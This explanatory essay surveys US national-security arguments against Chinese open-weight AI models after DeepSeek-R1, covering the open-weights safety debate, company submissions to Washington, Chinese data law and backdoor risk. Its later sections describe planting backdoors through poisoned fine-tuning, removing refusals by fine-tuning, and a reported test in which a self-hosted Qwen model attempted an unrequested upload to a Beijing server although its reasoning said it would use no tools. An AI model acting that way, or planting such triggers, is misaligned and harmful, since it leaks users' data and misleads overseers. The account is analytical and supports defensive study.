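# National-security arguments against Chinese open-weight AI models since DeepSeek-R1

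## Open-weight models and the safety dispute before DeepSeek

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, known as weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, US AI companies, officials and lawmakers have argued that Chinese open-weight models endanger national security. Critics answer that the companies are using security as a pretext for protection from cheap rivals. The argument was still going in December 2026. Much of its vocabulary comes from an older dispute, at its height in 2023 and 2024, over whether a company from any country should publish the weights of a powerful model.

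### Weights, apps and hosted services

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them to compute a response to the text a user enters. Developers set the weights through training, in which software processes enormous amounts of text and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Training is the expensive part. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the 3.3 million hours of chip time used to train Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, would have cost about $6 million to rent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost for leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of that training without paying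 for it.

Most people never handle a model's weights file. They use an app such as ChatGPT, or software that sends requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), which is called a hosted service. When the weights are published, a cloud company can also run the model for its customers, and users with suitable hardware can run it themselves.

| How someone uses the model | Who receives the text they enter | Who can change the model | What the developer can do afterwards |
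|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's app | The developer | The developer | Update it, block the user or shut it down |
| The developer's hosted service | The developer | The developer, and customers within limits it sets | The same |
| Open weights on another company's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company | Ask the host to remove it |
| Open weights on the user's own machine | Nobody else | The user | Nothing |

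A company that uses a Chinese model through a service hosted in China sends its documents there, but it can keep them on its own servers by running the same model itself. Much of the confusion in the later debate comes from treating these two cases as one.

Changing a model usually means fine-tuning it, or continuing its training for a while on new examples. A hospital might use medical notes, and a developer in Thailand might use Thai text. According to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, customising a model takes far less skill and computing power than training one from scratch. If a developer has trained its model to refuse certain requests, fine-tuning can also undo the refusals.

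A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once other people have copies. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights leaked almost at once. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, complained in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete its own listing, which puts off casual users, but people who already have the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A developer can also publish a repaired version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

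The largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware, so most of their users depend on cloud companies, which governments and copyright holders can pressure. NTIA noted that takedown requests are more effective against large, heavily used models than against small ones.

Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers who publish weights do not release their training code and data, and that Meta's Llama licences restrict what users may do.

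### The case against release, and the reply

Developers worried about publishing model weights years before DeepSeek became a concern. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages, smallest version first, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. Kapoor and colleagues recount that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during the staged release. After Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, users bypassed the model's filters, and nonconsensual pornographic images of real people soon spread across the internet.

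By 2023 the fear had grown to include weapons and attacks on infrastructure. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) set out the safety case at length. It argued that anyone with the weights can use fine-tuning to remove safeguards or add dangerous skills the model lacked, so the developer's safety tests may not apply to the versions people are using. The developer also cannot see what people do with their copies, whereas the operator of a hosted service can notice a customer asking about pathogens and close the account. Seger and colleagues were chiefly concerned that future models would help non-experts obtain biological or chemical weapons, or help hackers attack critical infrastructure. If that happened with an open model, they wrote, "there is no 'undo' function".

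They also addressed the comparison with ordinary software, where publishing the code tends to help defenders because more people find and fix the faults. They expected releasing highly capable models to help attackers more, because repairing a flaw in a model is slow research with no guaranteed result, and a malicious user has every reason to keep the unrepaired version. They proposed staged release, supervised access for researchers and, where the stakes were high enough, government oversight that might include licensing. They conceded that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the threshold for extreme harm. Their case rested on a forecast about capability, and it applied equally to models from any country, including the United States.

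Kapoor and colleagues replied that most of this literature addressed the wrong question and should have assessed marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with search engines, existing software and closed models. They argued that an analyst should name the threat, establish how bad it already is and what defences exist, show what open models add, consider how easily the defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They scored seven published studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. On biological weapons, for instance, they noted that an open model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the web, and they cited two experiments in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet alone.

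When the group applied the framework themselves, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images, which amateurs could now make of a specific person on a phone or laptop. They also said that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Their reply therefore showed that the danger was unproven, but it did not show that release was safe. A few of the 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and Mozilla, companies with an interest in open models, although the lead authors were at Princeton and Stanford.

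Supporters of open weights relied mainly on two benefits. The first is outside scrutiny. Researchers with the weights can look for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose, and can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models. The second is competition, since many firms can build products on a published model instead of renting from a few suppliers. Kapoor and colleagues qualified both points, noting that some questions can't be answered without the training data, which few developers publish, and that open weights do little to reduce the market power of companies that sell chips and computing.

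The US government took a middle position. After a consultation that drew 332 comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and it recommended monitoring. It had found no model, open or closed, that gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It acknowledged that, under its method, evidence of a model's danger might appear only after that model, or a similar one, had been released. Bengio and colleagues have since identified another problem with this approach, which is that small increases in risk, each acceptable when compared with the previous release, can add up to a large one. Because NTIA counted only the risk that a new model adds to weights already in circulation, each release, from any country, makes the next comparable release look harmless.

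The factual premises of this dispute have since changed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. How much open release adds to this danger remains disputed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear, but cites a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues for this.

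### Mostly American models

In 2024, restricting open weights and restricting China were separate questions, because the leading open models were mostly American. NTIA's list of notable open developers had no Chinese entries. It named Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI (British), Mistral (French), the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI. Meta was the most important of these. It had launched the Llama family in February 2023, and Fortune (2024) reported that by mid-2024 Llama had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy. A rule against publishing powerful weights would have affected Meta first.

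When China did come up, the worry was about China using American models, rather than Americans using Chinese ones. Some people wanted limits on American open models to "keep American AI out of China's hands", in a phrase that Just Security quotes. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz feared that the largest effect of Meta's biggest 2024 release would be to help America's rivals.

American and Chinese open models reversed positions within about a year. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks downloads, derivative models and performance, found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. In September of that year Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, replaced Llama as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder covered. From then on, a restriction on open weights and a restriction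 on Chinese AI would have affected many of the same models, so it became much harder to tell which of the two a speaker wanted.

### Four claims in one argument

The security case against Chinese models combines claims that need different evidence. A single paragraph of *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article in Just Security, covers security flaws in the models, how readily they help with hacking, the copying of American models, and the displacement of American open developers. *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026) separates the threats into poisoned software, intelligence collection, help for malicious actors, and economic displacement. But the first two both harm the user, and the list omits the complaint about copying, which American companies have pressed hard.

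The first kind of harm is to the user. In Fedasiuk's example, a start-up builds a coding assistant on DeepSeek's hosted service, and every request sends pieces of its private code to servers in China, where a 2017 law obliges companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. The example no longer applies once the start-up downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, as the Just Security article concedes. Any claim of harm then has to be about something in the weights themselves, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off).

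The argument that Chinese models help attackers is the 2023 safety argument against open weights, applied to a Chinese developer. The harm falls on a third party rather than the model's user. Fedasiuk writes that when someone asks for a kit to run a phishing scam, which tricks people into handing over their passwords, Claude and ChatGPT will almost always refuse, while DeepSeek's model will often comply. Downloading the model makes the problem worse, because no operator is monitoring its use. Banning American businesses from using the model would do little to help, because scammers can ignore the ban.

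The complaint about copying concerns how DeepSeek made its model. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to DeepSeek extracting large volumes of data through OpenAI's hosted service in 2024. DeepSeek is suspected of using the data for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If it did, OpenAI has a grievance, and Washington may have a reason to act against DeepSeek. But the distillation would not make the finished model less safe for a hospital that runs it on its own computers.

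Dependence is the slowest of the four dangers to develop and the hardest to test. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in a June 2026 report that wide adoption of Chinese AI gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage over the countries that adopt it. CNAS (2026) also makes the broadest version of this claim, which extends to ideology and espionage. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, chose Alibaba's Qwen as its foundation. Alibaba cannot take back the copy Singapore already has, so any leverage would have to come from what Singapore still wants, such as the next version or a licence on the same terms.

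## January to March 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and what US labs asked Washington to do

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up based in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working at length before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) said that R1 performed on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. DeepSeek published the weights under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and sell them. It also invited people to train other models on R1's outputs, and released six smaller models that it had made in that way.

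*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained the model. The company started with V3, the general language model it had released about a month earlier, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics, coding and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and the program scored them. Training then made the attempts that beat the average of the 16 more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek did not show the model examples of good reasoning. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

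The researchers called this version R1-Zero. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it performed worse outside mathematics and code. They therefore trained R1 itself in further stages, starting with several thousand readable examples. In the last stage, they also rewarded answers that separate models rated as helpful and safe. They had trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. They used these helpfulness and safety rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps.

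R1's price drew more attention than its method. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to R1 and $2.19 per million tokens it returned. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. DeepSeek's prices applied to its hosted service, and anyone who ran the downloaded weights paid for hardware instead.

Within days, DeepSeek's app displaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US App Store, as an interviewer noted on Michigan Public (2025). On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 17%. The company lost close to $600 billion in value, which NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* called the biggest one-day loss in US history. Fortune (2025) reported falls of more than 15% at two other chip companies, Broadcom and TSMC. If a strong model could be this cheap, Nvidia's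 customers might need fewer chips, and American AI companies might have less of a lead than investors had assumed.

Much of the alarm came from DeepSeek's claim that training V3 cost roughly $6 million, a figure that covers a single training run and leaves out the research behind it. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000, which DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. By then, people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

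### Altman on openness, Amodei on chips

On 31 January, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, answered questions on Reddit, and someone asked whether the company would release model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, that "we have been on the wrong side of history here", and that the company needed a different open-source strategy (quoted on Willison's blog, 2025). He added that this was his personal view, that some colleagues disagreed, and that the matter was not OpenAI's highest priority. Fortune's headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025), omitted these qualifications.

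OpenAI had held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but Altman gave no safety reason in this reply for keeping later models closed. In the same session, according to Thurrott's *Sam Altman Discusses DeepSeek and its Impact on OpenAI*, he called R1 a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would maintain a smaller lead than in previous years. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) around 1 April that OpenAI's change of position was due partly to DeepSeek and partly to business customers, who wanted models they could inspect and adapt. OpenAI published such models, called gpt-oss, in August.

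On 30 January, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said in an interview on Michigan Public that the company was still reviewing whether DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published his own response, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, two days before Altman's session. He argued that investors had misread the price. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as the American leaders of a year before should cost a quarter to a third as much. He judged V3 to be somewhat worse than those models, by about a factor of two in cost, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost roughly an eighth as much. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the gap was far smaller than the billions-to-millions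 comparison in circulation. The company DeepSeek also reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, worth around $1 billion.

In his view, the new development was that a Chinese company had reached this point on the curve first. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027, building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would have the chips, and if China did not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build better AI systems. He wrote that only export controls on chips could bring this about. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth.

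R1 complicated this argument, because a company under export controls had built a model that matched o1. Amodei replied that the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that DeepSeek had acquired many of its chips through loopholes. DeepSeek says it trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia designed to meet the 2022 limits and Washington banned from sale to China in 2023. That history is consistent with his account, but also with the view that each new control leaves room for another workaround. Amodei also wanted the government to ban sales to China of the H20, a chip still sold there at the time that is poor for training models but good for running them.

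Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain from a policy that deprives Chinese companies of chips. But Amodei did not ask for limits on Chinese models in the United States or mention that R1's weights were public. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, though he described them as "beholden to an authoritarian government".

He was more explicit a few days later in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, saying that most of what he had written would have been the same if DeepSeek had offered R1 only through its own servers. Commercially, he said, whether the weights were available was mostly "a red herring", because a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of how much it mattered as a competitor. He also thought the difference between open and closed models was overblown for many security purposes. He considered weak models harmless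 either way, and he did not want China to get a very powerful American model, whether by theft or by release.

In the interview, Amodei also connected competition with China to catastrophic risk. He worried that if the two countries were level, neither could slow down to make its systems safe. With a two-year lead, he suggested, American companies might use six months of it to work on safety, though he called this his best guess and said it might not work. Critics later said that China had replaced catastrophic risk as the justification for restrictions, but Amodei's February 2025 argument relied on both.

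### Anthropic's submission, 6 March

In February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy invited comments on an AI Action Plan, due by 15 March. Anthropic replied on 6 March. Amodei had already given ChinaTalk a version of what became by far the most widely repeated claim in that reply. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had no blocks at all against generating such information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", although they might be later that year or the next.

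The written version was a little milder. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that R1 had answered most of the biological weapons questions in its early tests, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. But it began the same sentence by conceding that DeepSeek's model "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities".

The test measured whether R1 would answer. A model can answer a question about a pathogen incorrectly or repeat what is in a library book, and Anthropic did not publish the questions, how many it asked or how often other models answered. The result shows that DeepSeek's safety training did not make R1 refuse such requests reliably. It is weaker evidence about marginal risk, the measure Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024.

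The finding is weaker still because R1's weights are open. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so a version of R1 that refused every question about weapons would only have delayed a determined user. The danger of an open-weight model is better judged by its knowledge, and Anthropic had found nothing alarming about R1's. In the same submission, Anthropic reported that its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic responded by keeping the weights private and running the model on servers where it can block requests. Its best argument was therefore about the next generation of open models, which might have Claude's knowledge and, like R1, answer questions about weapons.

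Anthropic presented R1 as a reason the government should be able to test future models quickly, whether "foreign or domestic". It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, and to have government scientists develop national-security tests with the intelligence agencies. It added that the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks.

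Anthropic's other main request was for tighter chip controls. It wanted Washington to ban sales of the H20 to China and to require countries at high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with the US before they could host data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Under a rule from January 2025, buyers in many countries could order up to about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth around $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic asked for a lower threshold. It also asked for more money for the office that enforces the controls. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) accurately summed up the submission at the time as a call for tighter chip controls and government oversight of testing.

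Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", which would apply to American models leaving the country. It did not specify which weights, or whether the restrictions would cover those that a company like Meta publishes as well as those stolen or transferred privately. It did not ask the government to ban DeepSeek's models or limit who could use them.

Anthropic's finding about R1 and biological weapons spread further than its concession to the White House that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. After a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Haley Stevens sent a written question to Anthropic's witness, Jack Clark (U.S. Congress, 2025). She recalled his testimony that R1 answered questions about biological weapons "with minimal refusal" while American models like Claude consistently refused. She asked how urgent the threat from such models was, and how Congress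 could require or encourage safety evaluations of foreign AI systems before they spread on US platforms and devices. Stevens took the threat as given and asked only about foreign models, whereas Anthropic had asked the White House for tests of models from every country.

### OpenAI's submission, 13 March

Lehane signed OpenAI's 15-page reply to the same invitation. In it, OpenAI described DeepSeek, made a request about data centres abroad and asked for relief from state laws. Much of the later confusion comes from conflating the three.

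Lehane (2025) called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and compared it with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker that Washington had spent years trying to keep out of Western networks. He wrote that building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure was a significant risk because the Chinese Communist Party could compel the company to manipulate them to cause harm. He also argued that using DeepSeek compromised users' privacy and security, because Chinese law required the company to hand over user data on demand. Linking to tests by the network company Cisco, he added that DeepSeek's models were more likely to explain how to commit identity fraud or steal intellectual property.

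He gave no figure for the subsidy and did not explain in what sense the state controlled the company. He claimed that the Party could carry out manipulation, but did not allege that it had. That is a legitimate way to reason about infrastructure, because a government that waits for proof of sabotage acts too late. But he needed to explain how the manipulation would reach users, and his description conflated two products with different risks.

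Lehane's point about user data applies to DeepSeek's app and hosted service but not to a copy of R1 on a hospital's own machines. Any manipulation of that copy would have to be in the weights before the download, or arrive with a later version that the hospital chose to install. Lehane did not separate these cases. He gave "freely available" as part of the reason users lose their privacy, although the free download is what allows them to keep it. The comparison with Huawei overlooks a similar difference, because a telecoms supplier maintains and updates the equipment it has sold, while a model's developer has no such connection to a file on someone else's server.

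### What the "Tier I" wording asked for

The request comes five pages after the description, in a section on export controls. It builds on the Biden administration's January 2025 "diffusion" rule, whose chip threshold Anthropic wanted to lower. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The eighteen countries in Tier 1 could get advanced American chips freely. Tier 3, which included China and other countries under US arms embargoes, could get almost none. All other countries were in Tier 2 and could get chips subject to caps and conditions.

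OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and move more countries into the top one. Lehane proposed that "Tier I" include American allies and other countries that committed to democratic principles for AI and were unlikely to let chips leak to China. In return, their data centres might have to meet security requirements, which he said "could include" a ban on Chinese military or intelligence ties, ownership by companies from Tier I countries, and strong cybersecurity. He also listed a ban on Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks", such as the theft of intellectual property.

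This condition would have applied to data centres abroad that wanted American technology. It would not have stopped an American company from using DeepSeek's models, or a student in Berlin from running a small version of R1 on a laptop. It was also tentative, one of several measures governments might adopt.

The ban could still have mattered a good deal. The full-size R1 needs data-centre hardware, and most data centres that run AI in allied countries use American chips. If all of them had to exclude a Chinese model, customers in those countries would have had few places to run it except on their own servers or in China. The wording leaves the scope of the ban unclear. Lehane may have meant to exclude Chinese models as a class, on the grounds that they violate privacy and create security risks, or only the Chinese models that do so. A copy of R1 running in a French data centre under French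 control sends no user data to China, so the ban would not clearly have covered it on the narrower reading. The submission gives no test for deciding.

The stated purpose was to protect American technology inside these data centres, including the weights of American models. Chinese chips or networking equipment in the same building could plausibly put those weights at risk. It is harder to see how a Chinese model's weights would do so, unless the model was acting as an agent with access to other systems.

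In the submission, Lehane wrote that making open models readily available to developers in friendly countries would strengthen America's advantage. He called the question of open or closed source "a false choice—we need both, and they can work in a complementary way". OpenAI had yet to act on this policy, and nearly three weeks later Fortune still described its approach as completely closed. Lehane also asked that any controls on model weights favour the spread of American models over Chinese ones. The submission recommended open weights as a way to compete while listing Chinese weights as a possible security risk. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from who made the model, but they are harder to reconcile with the 2023 safety case, which held that releasing the weights was itself the danger.

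### Relief from state laws

In the submission, Lehane also cited China as a reason to free American companies from domestic regulation. He counted 781 AI bills proposed in US states that year. He argued that such laws gave China an advantage because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with the federal government on testing and national security in return for protection from liability, including exemption from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that overriding state law would take an act of Congress.

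He made a similar argument about copyright. If Chinese developers could train on any data they liked while American companies could not rely on fair use, which permits some copying without permission, he said "the race for AI is effectively over".

The enforcement point is sound, since a California safety law would bind OpenAI but would be hard to apply to a company in Hangzhou. But DeepSeek's alleged subsidies, its legal duties to Beijing and the possibility of a backdoor have no bearing on whether OpenAI should have to test its own models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI and Anthropic differed more sharply on mandatory testing than on chips. Anthropic's submission treated binding tests as something the government might need to impose on American developers, and it did not ask for exemption from state laws. OpenAI asked for an exemption in exchange for taking part in a voluntary arrangement.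 Some of the relief it sought would have removed rules about catastrophic risk, which is why critics who call the national-security arguments a pretext rely so heavily on its submission.

OpenAI's requests did overlap with Anthropic's on testing. Lehane wanted the federal partnership to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence", a modest request and the document's most direct way to find out whether his description of DeepSeek was true.

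### Headlines and first reactions

The press reported a broader demand than OpenAI had made. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025), published the same evening, left data centres and tiers out of its headline, though the summary below said OpenAI had urged the government to "consider" a ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported that OpenAI wanted DeepSeek banned in government, the military and the intelligence services. The submission contains no such request. Its closest proposal is faster approval of AI tools for federal agencies, with criteria that could include US incorporation and a review of foreign ownership. DeepSeek would have failed those criteria, but it would have been excluded only from the faster approval process.

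OpenAI is partly to blame for the misreading. Someone who reads on page three that DeepSeek is like Huawei, and then finds "banning" and "models" in the same bullet point on page eight, will naturally connect them. OpenAI's description of DeepSeek supports a general ban, but Lehane asked only for a limited one and never explained why.

The first critics questioned OpenAI's motives. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, called the security argument a tiresome trope already used against Huawei and TikTok, and accused OpenAI of using democratic language to disguise protectionism. It too read the request as a ban on Chinese models throughout the Tier 1 countries. The comparison with TikTok fits DeepSeek's app well, since both services collect Americans' data under Chinese law, but it does not fit model weights on a user's own server. OpenAI's argument was weakest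 for those weights, and a ban on them would have been hardest to justify. Fortune (2025) focused on how often OpenAI cited China to support things it wanted anyway, including government contracts and a copyright exemption, and credited the company with "no small degree of chutzpah".

The Decoder compared the two submissions and described OpenAI's warnings as political and economic and Anthropic's as about biosecurity, which is a fair account of what each company said about R1. Anthropic's biosecurity finding led it to request testing capacity, while OpenAI's political warning led it to request trade conditions and deregulation.

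Other organisations drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek, and several defended open models in their submissions on the grounds of competition with China, according to a comparison in Just Security. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote that restricting open models would not improve public safety or national security and would hand leadership in the field to foreign adversaries. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that many developers in Africa already preferred DeepSeek because it was open, and urged Washington to keep American weights widely available. These groups feared the spread of Chinese models as much as OpenAI did, but they wanted American companies to respond by releasing more open models.

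CNAS went further, proposing that the United States take open Chinese models, strip out their hidden censorship and quickly release the modified versions. This assumes that a downloaded model can be separated from the company that made it, and that Americans could find and remove what they objected to in the weights.

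## 2025: Can a downloaded Chinese model harm its user?

People who use DeepSeek's app or hosted service send their text to a company in China. The objection to this rests mainly on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask for that help. If an agency wanted a user's conversations, DeepSeek would be legally required to cooperate and not to tell the user.

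The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with China, said in a report of 16 April 2025 that DeepSeek's app sends data back to China. It is reasonable to worry that Beijing could request this data, even without proof that it has, because the secrecy duty would keep such a request hidden. A law firm or a defence supplier has good reason to keep its documents off both the app and the hosted service.

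But the law can only make a company hand over what it has, and DeepSeek never receives the text that people enter into a copy of R1 running on their own machines. Hartford, who publishes uncensored models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that such a copy is more private than OpenAI's hosted service, which sends the user's text to someone else's servers.

Many companies refuse to run Chinese models even on their own premises. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote in a May 2025 post excerpted by Willison that some of the people refusing know the weights send no data back to their developers. He attributed their reluctance to the training data, which the developers keep private. Without it, he argued, nobody can rule out that a model adds security holes to the code it writes.

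Beijing could also use the intelligence law to press a developer to change a model before publishing it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers must give regulators lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions before launch. Origin, which describes these rules, looked for public evidence that any state gives its AI labs a ready-made backdoor and found none.

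### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger, which might be a phrase, a date or a customer's name. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. A developer can create a backdoor by including training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and anyone who fine-tunes a published model can do the same.

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, fine-tuned an open-weight model so that it reliably wrote code an attacker could exploit. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The experiment shows that a stranger who uploads a modified Llama or Qwen could plant a backdoor as easily as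 a government could, so the risk depends on who last trained the model as well as who first released it.

Finding a backdoor is much harder. An engineer who suspects an ordinary program can read its code, or reconstruct the code from the finished file, and follow what it does. R1 consists of 671 billion numbers, and nobody can work out from them how the model will respond to every prompt. Trying prompts one by one is also impractical. DeepSeek's models have a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^15 possible three-token triggers. A tester who tried a million a second would need over 30 years, and would still have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

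Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a contest to find backdoors in AI models. It trained backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, apparently using 20,000 hours of chip time. Entrants knew the backdoors were there, and they had the complete weights and a way to observe the models' internal activity. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes entering with a friend and setting up an automated assistant to send the models varied prompts, one of several approaches that did not quite work.

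Nobody has publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model. Viola Zhou of Rest of World reported this in August 2026, when US officials were citing backdoors as grounds for restrictions, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026). The AI security firm HiddenLayer had examined R1 and found no country-specific backdoor, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?*, which concluded that, technically, Qwen and DeepSeek pose the same security problems as Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

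Since backdoors are difficult to detect, a clean record is weak evidence that a model has none. The evidence is equally weak for American models, open or closed, and users of a closed model cannot even inspect the weights. Chinese models differ in that the Chinese state could compel their developers to insert a backdoor. That may be enough reason for an army or a power-grid operator to avoid these models. A small business running a translation tool has much less to worry about, because it is an unlikely target and the tool can do little damage.

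### A self-hosted model that tried to reach Beijing

Hartford invited sceptics to run DeepSeek's weights, watch their network traffic and see that nothing left the machine. That test works for a model that only returns text. The usual file format for weights stores numbers and cannot run commands by itself. But developers increasingly use models as agents, where software carries out the commands the model writes, and an agent with an internet connection can send data out.

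In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company, reported that a self-hosted copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and attempted the upload, although its written reasoning had indicated that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test environment had no internet connection. According to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, but there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions in that time.

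Cohere, which sells models to governments and competes with Qwen, said the attempted upload could be a leftover from training or a deliberate mechanism for calling home, according to The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload*. Cohere said it could not tell which was right. Outside researchers favoured the first explanation. According to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*, they reasoned that if Alibaba trained the model on thousands of practice tasks that saved files to the company's own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default.

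Critics also objected to a follow-up test in which Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it fill in the address, which was sometimes Alibaba's. The prompt steered the model towards the behaviour, so the test could not show how often it would occur otherwise, though Cohere says the original attempt happened without such help. Cohere then published its records. One researcher who analysed them found that the model could invent suspicious addresses but saw no evidence of a planted backdoor. In November, Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* also described the behaviour as likely accidental.

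Whatever its cause, the incident weakens the claim that downloading a model keeps data in-house. A model that uploads a company's records exposes them whether or not it was designed to. The remedy is also the same. Cohere's sandbox blocked the attempt because it had no internet access, and a company that limits where its agents can connect gets the same protection against American models.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

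Much of the evidence about Chinese models concerns faults that can arise without hidden intent, such as being easy to trick. The most prominent test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models.

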